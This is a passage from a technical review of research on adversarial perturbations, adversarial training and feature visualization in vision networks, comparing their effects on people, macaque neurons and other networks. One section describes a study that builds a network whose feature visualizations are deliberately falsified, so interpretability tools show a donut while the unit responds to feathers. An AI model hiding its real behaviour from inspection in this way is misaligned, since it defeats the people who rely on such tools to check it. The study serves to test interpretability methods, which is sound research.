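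The result was clearer when people compared the two kinds of perturbation directly. When they saw both on the same photograph, aimed at the same class and with a limit of 16, they preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the original photograph. On individual trials, people tended to choose the version with stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16. The self-attention networks also relied slightly more on shape. When shape and texture indicated different classes, they chose the class that matched the shape 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional networks.

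People ordinarily use edges and outlines to recognize objects, so the result fits the idea that the perturbations affect people by faintly altering visible shapes, rather than through patterns that only networks normally use. The result is not decisive, because the edge measure was only weakly related to people's choices and the experimenters did not vary edges separately from everything else.

The preference also shows that resemblance to the brain's layout does not explain why a network's perturbations affect people. Convolutional networks, unlike self-attention networks, copy some features of the visual system, such as small local filters.

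### What a forced choice can detect

Participants in all of these experiments had to choose from a fixed set of answers. This is a good way to detect a weak influence, because people often respond to signals they are not aware of. If participants could have answered "neither looks like a cat", most probably would have, and the bias would have disappeared from the data.

But the same method is a poor test of recognition. If Golan and colleagues had made people pick a digit for images that looked like none, the answers would have looked like judgments about which digit was present. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a "Cannot tell" button in its task because otherwise a lucky guess about a badly degraded image would count as recognition.

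Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, but a classifier has only one kind of answer for both cases. They suggest that the fooling images look like bagels and pinwheels only in the way the cloud looks like a dog, and that the people in their experiments, like the networks, were picking the most suitable label available. This is a sensible reading of their data, and it means that they and Dujmović and colleagues largely agree about what participants were doing.

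A forced choice doesn't guarantee that people will agree with networks, either. Reznik and colleagues gave people a forced choice about images on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed. Each network predicted individual people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other people predicted them at least 85% of the time.

### Whether brief viewing makes people more like networks

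Elsayed and colleagues showed images briefly because people make mistakes under those conditions, so a small perturbation could change their answers. They also hoped that a short display would limit feedback in the brain from later stages to earlier ones, so that people would behave more like networks that pass activations only forward.

Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, tested the second idea on ordinary photographs, many of them blurred or noisy. They showed the photographs for between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and compared people's mistakes with those of ten networks. Their measure, error consistency, has the same form as the correction for guessing:

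$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. For example, if two observers are each right 80% of the time, c_exp is 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). If c_obs is 80%, κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

κ never rose above 0.4, the value already known from longer displays. It should have peaked at some short viewing time if feedback separated people from networks. Klein and colleagues conclude that people and networks already differ early in visual processing. Their result doesn't contradict the 2018 experiment, because they did not use optimized images, but it undermines the second reason for the brief display. The first reason still holds, but showing two versions of one photograph serves the same purpose without a time limit.

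### What an ensemble and a simulated retina select

Optimizing against several networks at once probably helped these perturbations affect people, as it helped metamers transfer to other networks. Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, and the result looked less and less like a dog as they reduced the ensemble from ten networks to one. They judged this by eye, on a single image that was not part of the experiment, and left a proper test for later.

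In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues added random rotations, shifts and resizing to the search so that the perturbations would still work on different screens and from different angles. This also removes patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, which are among the most likely to be quirks of a single network.

The simulated retina seems to matter less. Elsayed and colleagues suspected it was important, again because the cat looked less like a dog without it, but the 2023 team found no reliable increase in bias from adding it. That result also weakens Firestone's suggestion about the limits of the eye, since he cited the 2018 retina as evidence for it. But the cases differ somewhat, because he was discussing images made from noise rather than perturbed photographs.

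*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (2025) found a similar limit for standard networks, using models of human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Tiny targeted perturbations produced brain-like changes in the models built on robustified networks but not in those built on standard ones. The study used existing brain scans of responses to natural scenes, so it tested models of the brain and did not measure people's reactions to the perturbed images.

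The perturbations that slightly biased people in the 2018 and 2023 studies had to work on six or ten networks at once, so a perturbation made against one standard network, without the random rotations and shifts, would probably affect people even less.

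## Whether adversarial training brings networks closer to people or only to each other

Perturbations made against standard networks shift people's answers by less than ten percentage points, even when optimized to fool six or ten networks at once. Those made against a single adversarially trained network can shift people's answers far more.

### Perturbations that change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs of nine kinds of animal (dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects) using four versions of ResNet-50. One version was standard, and the other three were adversarially trained to withstand perturbations of up to 1, 3 or 10. Participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine categories.

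These sizes are straight-line distances between the altered image and the original, with each color value running from 0 to 1. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 or less does not stop people from recognizing an object. A change of size 30, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, would alter each by about 20 of 255 brightness levels. But the search can also concentrate the change, for example by altering a patch of 69 by 69 pixels by a quarter of the full range and leaving the rest of the image alone.

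At size 30, perturbations made with the network adversarially trained at 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the search aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time. Guessing would give 11%, and people who still clearly saw a dog would choose "crab" less often than that. Neither the standard network's perturbations nor blending in a real photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, had a targeted effect. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain the result by itself.

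In the terms of the first section, the search had simply produced pictures of the target class. We still learn a lot about the network from this, because the search had no image generator to make its results look natural. It also went ten times further from the photographs than the perturbations used in the network's training.

People were less sensitive than networks, needing perturbations about twice as large to make as many errors as a second ResNet-50 trained the same way with a different random seed. Viewing time mattered little between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the image only briefly.

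The targeted effect also persisted with other starting images. It was 51% for photographs of the same animals from another source, 55% for arbitrary photographs, and 70% for pure noise. The 70% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories, and a participant choosing among nine options can pick "bird" even if the image only vaguely resembles one.

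The effect on people depended on the size and type of perturbation limit used in adversarial training. Perturbations from the network trained with a limit of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained with a limit of 3, and perturbations from the network trained with a limit of 10 had to be larger to disrupt people's answers as often. Networks trained with a limit on each pixel produced a significantly weaker targeted effect than those trained with a straight-line limit. Similarly, in the two-number world in the first section, only the straight-line limit favored the network that read inputs as the person did. But Gaziv and colleagues tested only one architecture, so it is unclear how general these comparisons are.

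### Perturbations that steer neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo reported in 2019 that images synthesized with a network could activate chosen neurons in an intermediate visual area of the primate brain unusually strongly. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) targeted the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the macaque pathway for recognizing objects. They also set a harder goal, to change the activity of some recording sites without disturbing the others.

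Each experiment took two days. On the first, the researchers typically recorded ten sites while a monkey looked at more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a weighted sum of an adversarially trained ResNet-50's activations to each site's responses, then searched for perturbations of new photographs that should produce the intended change. The monkey saw the perturbed photographs on the second day.

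In four experiments with three monkeys, a site's response typically changed in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of its normal responses. About four standard deviations cover the whole normal range. The intended change was about 2.6 times as large as the unintended one. In a test that targeted one site at a time, a site that fired 54 to 294 times a second for the original photographs fired 514 times a second on average for the perturbed ones.

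The model predicted larger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed. Errors in fitting the weights can cause a large shortfall on their own, so the gap need not mean that the monkeys' visual systems differ from the network. In a simulation that replaced the monkey with units from the network itself, the ratio of intended to unintended change was still a fifth of the prediction.

This experiment is a weaker test of transfer than the one with human participants, because the monkey's own recordings were used to build the model that generated the images. The main results also include no standard network for comparison. For that comparison, Reznik and colleagues cite an August 2026 study by Prince, Wang and colleagues as evidence that adversarially trained networks give stronger control over neurons than standard ones.

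Most of the perturbations were nearly invisible, although they pushed neurons beyond their normal range. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to the same perception. If so, the macaque experiments show that the perturbations can steer neurons, but not that they change what an animal recognizes.

The evidence for the human brain so far consists of predictions from models fitted to existing scans. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found that models built on different standard networks predicted the scans about equally well, yet a perturbation that strongly affected one model barely affected the others. Perturbations from models built on adversarially trained networks transferred better, especially to other models of that kind. When these perturbations were allowed to be large enough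 to have a strong effect, those targeting a face-selective brain area made an image look more like a face or less like one.

### When two adversarially trained networks disagree

All these searches use one network to find a change in one direction. Controversial stimuli are a stricter test because each is an image chosen so that at least one of two networks must be wrong about it.

Golan and colleagues made images that two classifiers of digits or small photographs would label differently. When one classifier was adversarially trained and the other was standard, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one, which supports the idea that adversarial training brings networks closer to people. When both were adversarially trained, the images were often unrecognizable. Such images show that both classifiers are confident without good reason, but reveal little about where people would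 draw the line between two categories.

Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by using an image generator to keep their images object-like. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers, and eight categories that included lions, race cars and container ships. They generated three images for each combination of a classifier pair and an ordered category pair, 1,008 in total. Sixty people judged the images, with ten people judging each one.

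| What predicts a person's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A classifier, on images made to set it against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four classifiers, on images made with two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 adversarially trained classifiers that the search never used | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other participants | 85.0–86.8% |

The top row looks bad partly because of the experiment's design. Every answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers being compared, so the four classifiers' agreement rates had to average 50%, however well or badly the classifiers matched people.

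The design allowed the four rates to differ substantially from 50%. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose category preferences matched one classifier's, with a realistic amount of variation between people. That classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. In the most lopsided of the six pairings, real participants sided with one classifier 57.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split.

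Even on images that all ten people put in the same category, the classifiers agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, so ambiguous images don't explain the result either. When the analysis took confidence into account, the two convolutional classifiers showed a faint sign of similarity to people. They scored 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, both significantly above zero.

The 17 uninvolved classifiers are more informative, because nothing fixed their average at 50%. They matched people better than the targeted classifiers did, so much of the mismatch must be specific to the targeted classifiers. But the uninvolved classifiers' average of 67.3% was still 14 points below the agreement between two people, so some of the mismatch is common to adversarially trained classifiers. Within this group, the classifiers most resistant to perturbations matched people no better than the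 rest.

All 21 classifiers were trained to resist perturbations with a limit on each pixel, the kind of training that gave the weaker targeted effect on people in 2023. The experiment didn't test standard classifiers on the 1,008 images, so it can't measure how much adversarial training helped. It rules out the strong claim that a robust network has human categories, but robust networks may still be closer to people than standard ones.

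Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to its training images. This may explain why a network that can change a picture of a dog so that people see a crab fails so badly here. Their classifiers were trained with a limit of 4/255 per color value, which corresponds to a straight-line distance of at most 6, while two photographs are typically 130 apart. Further out, the training does not directly determine where one category ends and the next begins.

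That can't be the whole explanation, because the perturbations from 2023 went well beyond the training limit and still worked. The two searches also have different targets. A search for "crab" on one network can succeed with any image that the network scores highly enough as a crab, including the many that people would also call crabs. A search for disagreement avoids those images. A network whose boundary is only roughly in the right place could therefore do well on the first test and still fail the second.

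One possible remedy is to train classifiers on what the images in each category look like, as well as on how to tell the categories apart. Golan and colleagues found that these classifiers predicted people's judgments of digits and small photographs better than classifiers trained only to tell the categories apart. It is unknown whether this advantage holds for ImageNet categories.

### Invariances that get less human with depth

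Adversarial training also makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognize, but an invariance search by Tausani and colleagues suggests the improvement is uneven. They showed 25 people images made with ResNet50 and asked them to choose among 12 categories.

The first test used feature visualizations of class units. People recognized those from the adversarially trained network about as accurately as natural photographs, and those from the standard network much less accurately. Taken alone, this result suggests that adversarial training closed most of the gap between networks and people.

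The invariance images were a harder test. To make them, the search pushes an image away from a photograph while keeping the class unit's response steady. Pushing at the level of pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, pushing at a middle stage changed texture and color, and pushing at a late stage changed the viewpoint or added copies of the object. People found the adversarially trained network's images harder to recognize when the search pushed at later stages, though still easier than the standard network's.

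So the network's tolerance for changes in brightness is fairly similar to people's, but its tolerance for changes in an object's form and arrangement is less similar. However, the search doesn't hold the unit's response exactly constant. In one pixel-level test, the unit's activation fell by about a third on average, so some of the images may have been poorer examples of the class for the network too.

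Other networks judged the same images. Among them, the accuracy of every adversarially trained network, but only some standard ones, rose and fell across the conditions much as people's did. This is a different kind of evidence of closeness to people, since these networks had not generated the images.

When training limited the change to each pixel, the invariance images stayed recognizable at every depth or became more so. Tausani and colleagues take this to mean that such training produces more interpretable invariances. That is surprising, because the same kind of training had the weaker effect on people in 2023. But Tausani and colleagues tested these images only on other networks with the same kind of training. Those networks may have recognized the images because the invariances are closer to those of people, or because networks trained this way share invariances that people lack.

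### Evidence that the networks grow closer to each other

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests whether adversarial training makes networks more alike by comparing transfer among standard classifiers with transfer among adversarially trained ones. The table shows how often a plain gradient search against ResNet-50 caused a wrong answer in ResNet-50 and in three other designs.

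| Networks | Limit per color value | ResNet-50 itself | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4/255 | 100% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 4/255 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Standard | 16/255 | 100% | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 88.2% | 19.8% | 51.4% | 39.6% |

At the smaller limit, the raw transfer rates barely differ. But adversarially trained networks are hard to fool even with a direct attack, so a fairer measure divides each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same observer. This adjusted rate averages about 18% across all twelve pairings of the four adversarially trained networks. For the standard networks it is about 3%, assuming that direct attacks nearly always succeed on them, as they do on ResNet-50. Sharing an architecture did not make up for a difference in training method.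 At the smaller limit, perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and the reverse happened 5.6% of the time.

The difference is much clearer at the larger limit of 16/255, but another explanation is also more plausible there. That limit allows a straight-line distance of up to 24, close to the 30 that changed what people saw. If a perturbation makes a dog look less like a dog to everyone, it will fool other networks too, so its transfer is as much a sign that networks are close to people as that they are close to each other.

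A plain search also makes standard networks look more different than they are. With OPS, a search that varies the image as it runs, perturbations from the standard ResNet-50 fooled the other three standard networks 71.9% of the time on average at the larger limit. Among the adversarially trained networks, the rate was 40.0% with the same search. Standard networks evidently share a good deal that a plain search misses because it finds one network's quirks first. Part of the effect of adversarial training may be to remove those quirks, which leaves even a plain search with little to use except what other networks also respond to.

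*Defense That Attacks* used a stronger search and found substantial transfer among standard networks as well. It perturbed 2,000 photographs by up to 16/255 against four small networks, then measured the accuracy of eight larger ones on the results. Both groups came in standard and adversarially trained versions.

| Source of the perturbations | Accuracy of standard observers | Accuracy of adversarially trained observers |
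|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Comparing the two columns directly is misleading because the adversarially trained observers classified only about 59% to 69% of unaltered photographs correctly. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem because the observers are the same. Switching to adversarially trained sources lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points for standard observers and 35 for adversarially trained ones. The perturbations therefore transferred somewhat better to networks in general and much better to networks with the same kind of training.

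The 17 uninvolved classifiers in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with people. But the search had picked images on which four similar classifiers disagreed, and the 17 would tend to disagree on such images too. They therefore probably agreed with each other less often than they would on other unusual images.

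Brain recordings provide the clearest case of adversarial training bringing networks closer only to each other. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) compares how strongly different systems lean toward one category or another on each image. For cats and dogs, for example, the method finds the direction in a system's activations that best separates the two, then records how far along it each image falls. Two systems can both separate cats from dogs almost perfectly while placing different cats closest to the dogs. The measure detects this difference because it correlates the two systems' image positions within one category.

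The recordings came from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds. After correction for noise, the correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57, while the average correlation between a monkey and a standard network was 0.29 across 43 networks. Adversarial training markedly raised the correlations between networks but did not raise their correlations with the monkeys, which were lower than those of a representative set of standard networks.

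This result can be consistent with the success of an adversarially trained network in steering macaque neurons. In the steering experiments, the researchers chose the weights that best matched the recorded neurons, so they could draw on whichever parts of the network were most like the monkey. Qian and colleagues used the direction that best separates the categories in each system. A network can model some neurons well and still rank cats differently from a monkey. The Qian study also used only two monkeys, with 100 neurons from each, and no optimized images, so it doesn't directly show how either system responds to unusual inputs.

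### How a network can move closer to both and still fail

A three-number version of the toy world shows how these findings fit together. In natural inputs, the numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ are always equal, and their sign is the class. A person averages all three, while standard network A uses only x₁ and standard network B uses only x₂. Adversarial training with a straight-line limit favors using all three equally. Suppose it has gone only partway, producing network C, which averages x₁ and x₂, and network D, which averages x₂ and x₃.

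The input starts at (1, 1, 1) and moves in the direction that changes the attacked network's response fastest. The table shows how far it has to move before each observer's answer changes.

| Network under attack | Its own answer | The other network of its kind | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (standard) | 1.00 | never (B) | 3.00 |
| C (adversarially trained) | 1.41 | 2.83 (D) | 2.12 |

With a limit of 2.2, the perturbation made for C changes the person's answer but the one made for A does not, much as in the 2023 experiment. Changing the person's answer takes a perturbation one and a half times as large as changing C's. Transfer between networks has also gone from impossible to possible, so adversarial training has worked by both measures.

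Suppose we search for inputs on which C and D disagree. One is (2, −1, −0.5), which C classifies as positive and D as negative. The average is positive, so the person agrees with C. Another is (0.5, 1, −2), where C and D give the same answers as before but the average is negative, so the person agrees with D. By symmetry, each network agrees with the person on half of all such inputs, although both are closer to the person than A or B is. A fifth network that averages x₁ and x₃, and wasn't used in the search, would agree with the person on about 82% of these inputs if they were spread evenly in all directions.

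In this version, the networks become more alike because both become more like the person. But adversarial training could instead have led both networks to average x₁ and x₂. They would then agree on every input, and every perturbation would transfer fully between them, but both would still ignore x₃ and disagree with the person on about a fifth of inputs. The correlations with macaque recordings look more like this second case, while the human experiments from 2023 look more like the first.

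Real networks could easily be a mixture, with many individual quirks gone but some shared blind spots remaining. Gaziv and colleagues showed the 2023 perturbations to people and to a second network of the same design. Testing the same images on adversarially trained networks of other designs could help separate the two effects. If those networks responded much more strongly than people do, shared blind spots would be the likelier explanation.

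## How much of a recognizable image comes from the constraints on the search

The 2023 perturbations that changed what people saw came from adversarially trained networks, and the search limited only the size of the change. Recognizable images made with standard networks usually depend on a prior that keeps the search near natural-looking images. Such an image might reflect either a concept that the network shares with people or the prior that researchers built into the search.

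### Why an unconstrained search finds noise

Most possible images look like noise, and some of them activate a unit more strongly than any photograph does. Convolutional networks also bias the search toward fine patterns because they shrink their representations by moving a filter several pixels at a time. If a filter adds up three neighboring pixels in a row and moves two pixels at a time, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 count twice, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 count once. A search for a larger total will therefore brighten pixels 3 and 5 twice as fast as their neighbors, producing stripes that are unrelated to what the network learned.

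*Feature Visualization* names this effect as an important cause of the noise but not a full explanation. The noise seems to be worse in newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used a ViT to make ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Even with an older prior that favored coarse patterns, the images had far more fine detail than photographs do. The paper did not find this excess detail in older networks such as VGG.

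### What each constraint adds

A smoothness penalty adds the information that neighboring pixels in photographs usually have similar colors. It penalizes real edges as well as noise, so it also weakens outlines that the network may depend on.

Randomly shifting and scaling the image adds the information that an object stays the same when it moves slightly. Before each step, the program in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5% and rotates it by up to 5 degrees. The search must then find an image that works on average across these changes. In the filter example, shifting the image by one pixel half the time makes every pixel count 1.5 times on average, so the stripes disappear.

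Other searches adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Rescaling the waves so that coarse and fine ones start on an equal footing rules out no image, but it changes which images the search reaches first. Fel and colleagues go further and fix every magnitude r at its average over ImageNet photographs, so that the search can change only the phases φ:

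$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\,a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big]$$

Here a is the activation to maximize, τ is a random crop with added noise, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. Half of the numbers that define the image now come from photographs. But those numbers are the same for every class, so they can't be why one picture looks like a shark and another like a tractor. People also recognize objects mainly by phase, which this method sets by optimizing against the network.

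A pretrained generator adds much more, because it has learned the shapes, textures and lighting of whole objects. The generator that Tausani and colleagues used turns 4,096 numbers into an image. Reznik and colleagues searched over only 130, two of which set how much of each candidate class to draw. With a generator this strong, the network's responses only select among finished objects. For example, the search could still produce a goldfish with detailed fins and scales if the network had learned only the color of goldfish.

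*VITAL* (2025) makes its images more realistic by matching the distribution of a network's activations to the one real images produce. In two user studies, people found these images easier to interpret than those from earlier methods. Because the method relies on real images, this improvement alone doesn't show that the network's concepts are closer to people's than earlier images suggested.

### What the pictures tell people about a network

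If a picture shows what a unit responds to, it should help people predict the unit's response to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), with ten people and units from throughout Inception V1, a convolutional classifier. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either photographs or feature visualizations made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

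Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a different square covered. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 people online and analyzed responses from 50 for each type of reference image. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tasks.

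| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

The 82% is good evidence that the visualizations contain information from the network. The prior was the same for every unit, so participants couldn't have used it to identify which photograph a particular unit responds to.

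People did better with photographs, however, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, with 91% accuracy for photographs against 72% for visualizations, and experts did no better than other participants. Photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the visualizations are meant to explain how a network handles natural images, which is a fair defense of the task. They also chose test photographs from the extremes of each unit's responses, so accuracy would probably be lower for more typical pairs.

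In the second task, which tested whether people could tell which part of a photograph a unit responds to, visualizations helped no more than photographs did. Optimization could have had an advantage here, because a unit that responds to dogs' eyes will also have whole dogs in its top photographs, while a visualization might show only the eyes. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. The two lead researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants. The visualizations seem to tell people roughly what a unit responds to, but little about which part of an image causes the response.

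### Visualizations unrelated to normal behavior

A picture can come entirely from the network and still be misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which a unit responds to feathers in photographs but has a donut as its visualization. They started with a feather unit F and a donut unit D, then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during a search. The new unit A combines them, with k a very large number:

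$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max\big(0,\; F - k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During a search that starts from noise, E is 0, so A equals D and the search produces a donut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 a false visualization in this way. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E had the correct value 99.5% of the time. With another method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

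If a stronger prior kept the search close enough to photographs for E to remain at 1, the search would find the feathers. Constraints can therefore remove a false result as well as create one.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception V1. At each layer, they correlated the activations for each class's visualization with those for photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network evidently processes the two kinds of image differently before classifying both as "cat". They ran this check only on class units and one visualization method, but recommend it for any new method.

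Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. They also prove that, for neural networks in general, this knowledge guarantees no better prediction for other inputs than always guessing the midpoint, because another possible unit has the same two extremes and behaves differently elsewhere. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and the 82% accuracy in the first experiment shows that visualizations of real units support useful predictions.

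### Recognizable images from an image-text classifier

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained detailed pictures without a generator. They used CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into lists of 512 numbers and learns to give matching pairs similar lists. Their search looks for an image whose list matches that of a caption such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". It builds the image from grids at many resolutions and adjusts them all at once:

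$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{224} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Each P_r is an r by r grid of colors, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. The tanh function keeps the sum within the range of valid colors. The search also used three CLIP models at once, along with random shifts and noise.

Changing the pixels directly produced images that looked like noise. Adding the shifts, noise and extra models produced some structure, but only the full method produced a coherent picture. Fort and Whitaker conclude that classifiers contain rich knowledge of how to generate images. But much of what makes the pictures look natural may instead come from the constraints on the search.

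One of their observations fits the alternative better than they suggest. In natural images, the power of a wave that repeats f times across the image falls roughly as 1/f², and their pictures have the same property. But the grids can produce this without any help from CLIP. One number in an r-by-r grid controls about (224/r)² pixels, and a grid can hold a wave only if r is greater than about 2f. A small step of gradient descent therefore multiplies the wave's strength in the gradient by about

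$$\sum_{r>2f}^{224} \Big(\frac{224}{r}\Big)^2 \approx \frac{224^2}{2f}$$

for waves that are not too fine. Power is strength squared, so even a gradient of pure noise would give an image whose power falls roughly as 1/f². The natural-looking spectrum is therefore weak evidence about what CLIP knows.

The grids contain no information about volcanoes, so the shape of the mountain and its plume must come from CLIP. Some CLIP models also gave much worse pictures for no obvious reason, which would be surprising if the search alone made the pictures recognizable.

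Each reading therefore explains part of the result. CLIP contains information about what a volcano looks like, and the search favors a coherent picture over noise that matches the caption equally well. A model that generates images needs both that information and a preference for coherent pictures. Fort and Whitaker show that CLIP has the information, but their noisy result from changing pixels directly suggests that it lacks the preference.

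### Dividing the credit

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formula that separates the two contributions. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) the activation of the unit. Of all the ways to sample images with a given average activation, the one that stays closest to natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

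$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose a photograph activates the unit at 6 and a noise image at 10, but the photograph is e⁴⁰ times as probable among natural images. With β at 1, the photograph is still e³⁶ times as likely to appear. With β above 10, the noise image becomes the likelier one, although neither the network nor the images have changed.

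Nobody knows p exactly, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The diffusion model also adds content of its own. Experiments can measure more directly how much of a recognizable image comes from the constraints on the search and how much comes from the model it was optimized against.

Running the same search on an untrained network shows what the prior contributes on its own. Fort and Whitaker did not run this control, but the calculation above suggests that with an untrained network, their method would still produce much of the natural spectrum but not the volcano.

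Repeating the search with the same prior but another trained network shows whether the network affects the image. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) come close to this control in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They applied a multi-resolution search to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also takes images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they looked for an image whose representation at a chosen layer pointed in the same direction as the word's. They then told GPT-5, which was not used in the search, the category and had it guess what each image showed.

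When images were optimized against layer 1 of Gemma, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the activities and about half of the animals. At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell to almost nothing in nearly every category, although the search was much the same. Images optimized against InternVL 3 8B showed no such drop for animals. The prior alone therefore can't produce a recognizable animal. The failures are harder to interpret because the search may have had a poor target. In Gemma's middle layers, the representations of "apple" and "orange" were closer to white noise than to photographs of either fruit.

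Tausani and colleagues also used the same generator for both networks when they compared a standard ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one. The generator alone therefore can't explain why people recognized one network's images more often.

Searching without a prior tests how recognizable an image is when only the network constrains it. In such searches, late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks are more recognizable than those from standard networks. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search on a standard network closed only part of this gap.

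Recognition also needs to be measured, because a researcher who knows the caption will find the volcano more easily than someone who doesn't. Fort and Whitaker report no recognition rates. Wybitul and colleagues do, but the rates depend heavily on the question. GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals when it wasn't told the category, and when told the category was "season", it could be right about a quarter of the time by guessing. Some images contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing. Wybitul and colleagues also think people would struggle with many images that GPT-5 recognized, so its recognition rates can't replace a test with people.

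### Whether an unconstrained search is neutral

Searching without a prior is also a choice, because it leads to images unlike any that the network or a person has learned from, yet it seems to serve as the neutral baseline in these controls. Reznik and colleagues point out that classifiers learn to tell kinds of objects apart, not to tell objects from non-objects.

Even without a prior, the search favors some images over others. A gradient step goes in the direction that improves the result fastest for a given amount of change, so the direction depends on how we measure change. *Feature Visualization* shows that limiting the largest change to any pixel encourages fine patterns, while measuring change in rescaled frequency components discourages them, though both are valid ways to pursue the same goal.

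This objection limits what an unconstrained search can show about typical behavior, but an unrecognizable metamer is still evidence of an invariance that people lack. The right search depends on the question:

| Search | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| No prior | Does the network treat any images alike that people would not? |
| Smoothness, shifts, waves or several resolutions | What visible pattern drives the unit, if the image has ordinary structure? |
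| Pretrained generator | Where does the network draw its boundaries among natural-looking images? |
| Choosing from existing photographs | What does the unit respond to in ordinary use? |

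## Whether similarity scores on natural inputs agree with transfer tests

Unlike optimized inputs, which partly reflect the search that produced them, similarity scores require no search. A researcher gives two systems the same photographs, records how each one represents them, and calculates how alike the two sets of representations are. Most of the evidence that separately trained networks are converging comes from such scores. If the scores agreed with transfer tests, researchers could also use them in place of those tests, with less effort.

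### Three ways to score similarity

Two networks rarely produce the same number of activations, let alone in the same order, so these scores compare how inputs relate to one another within each network.

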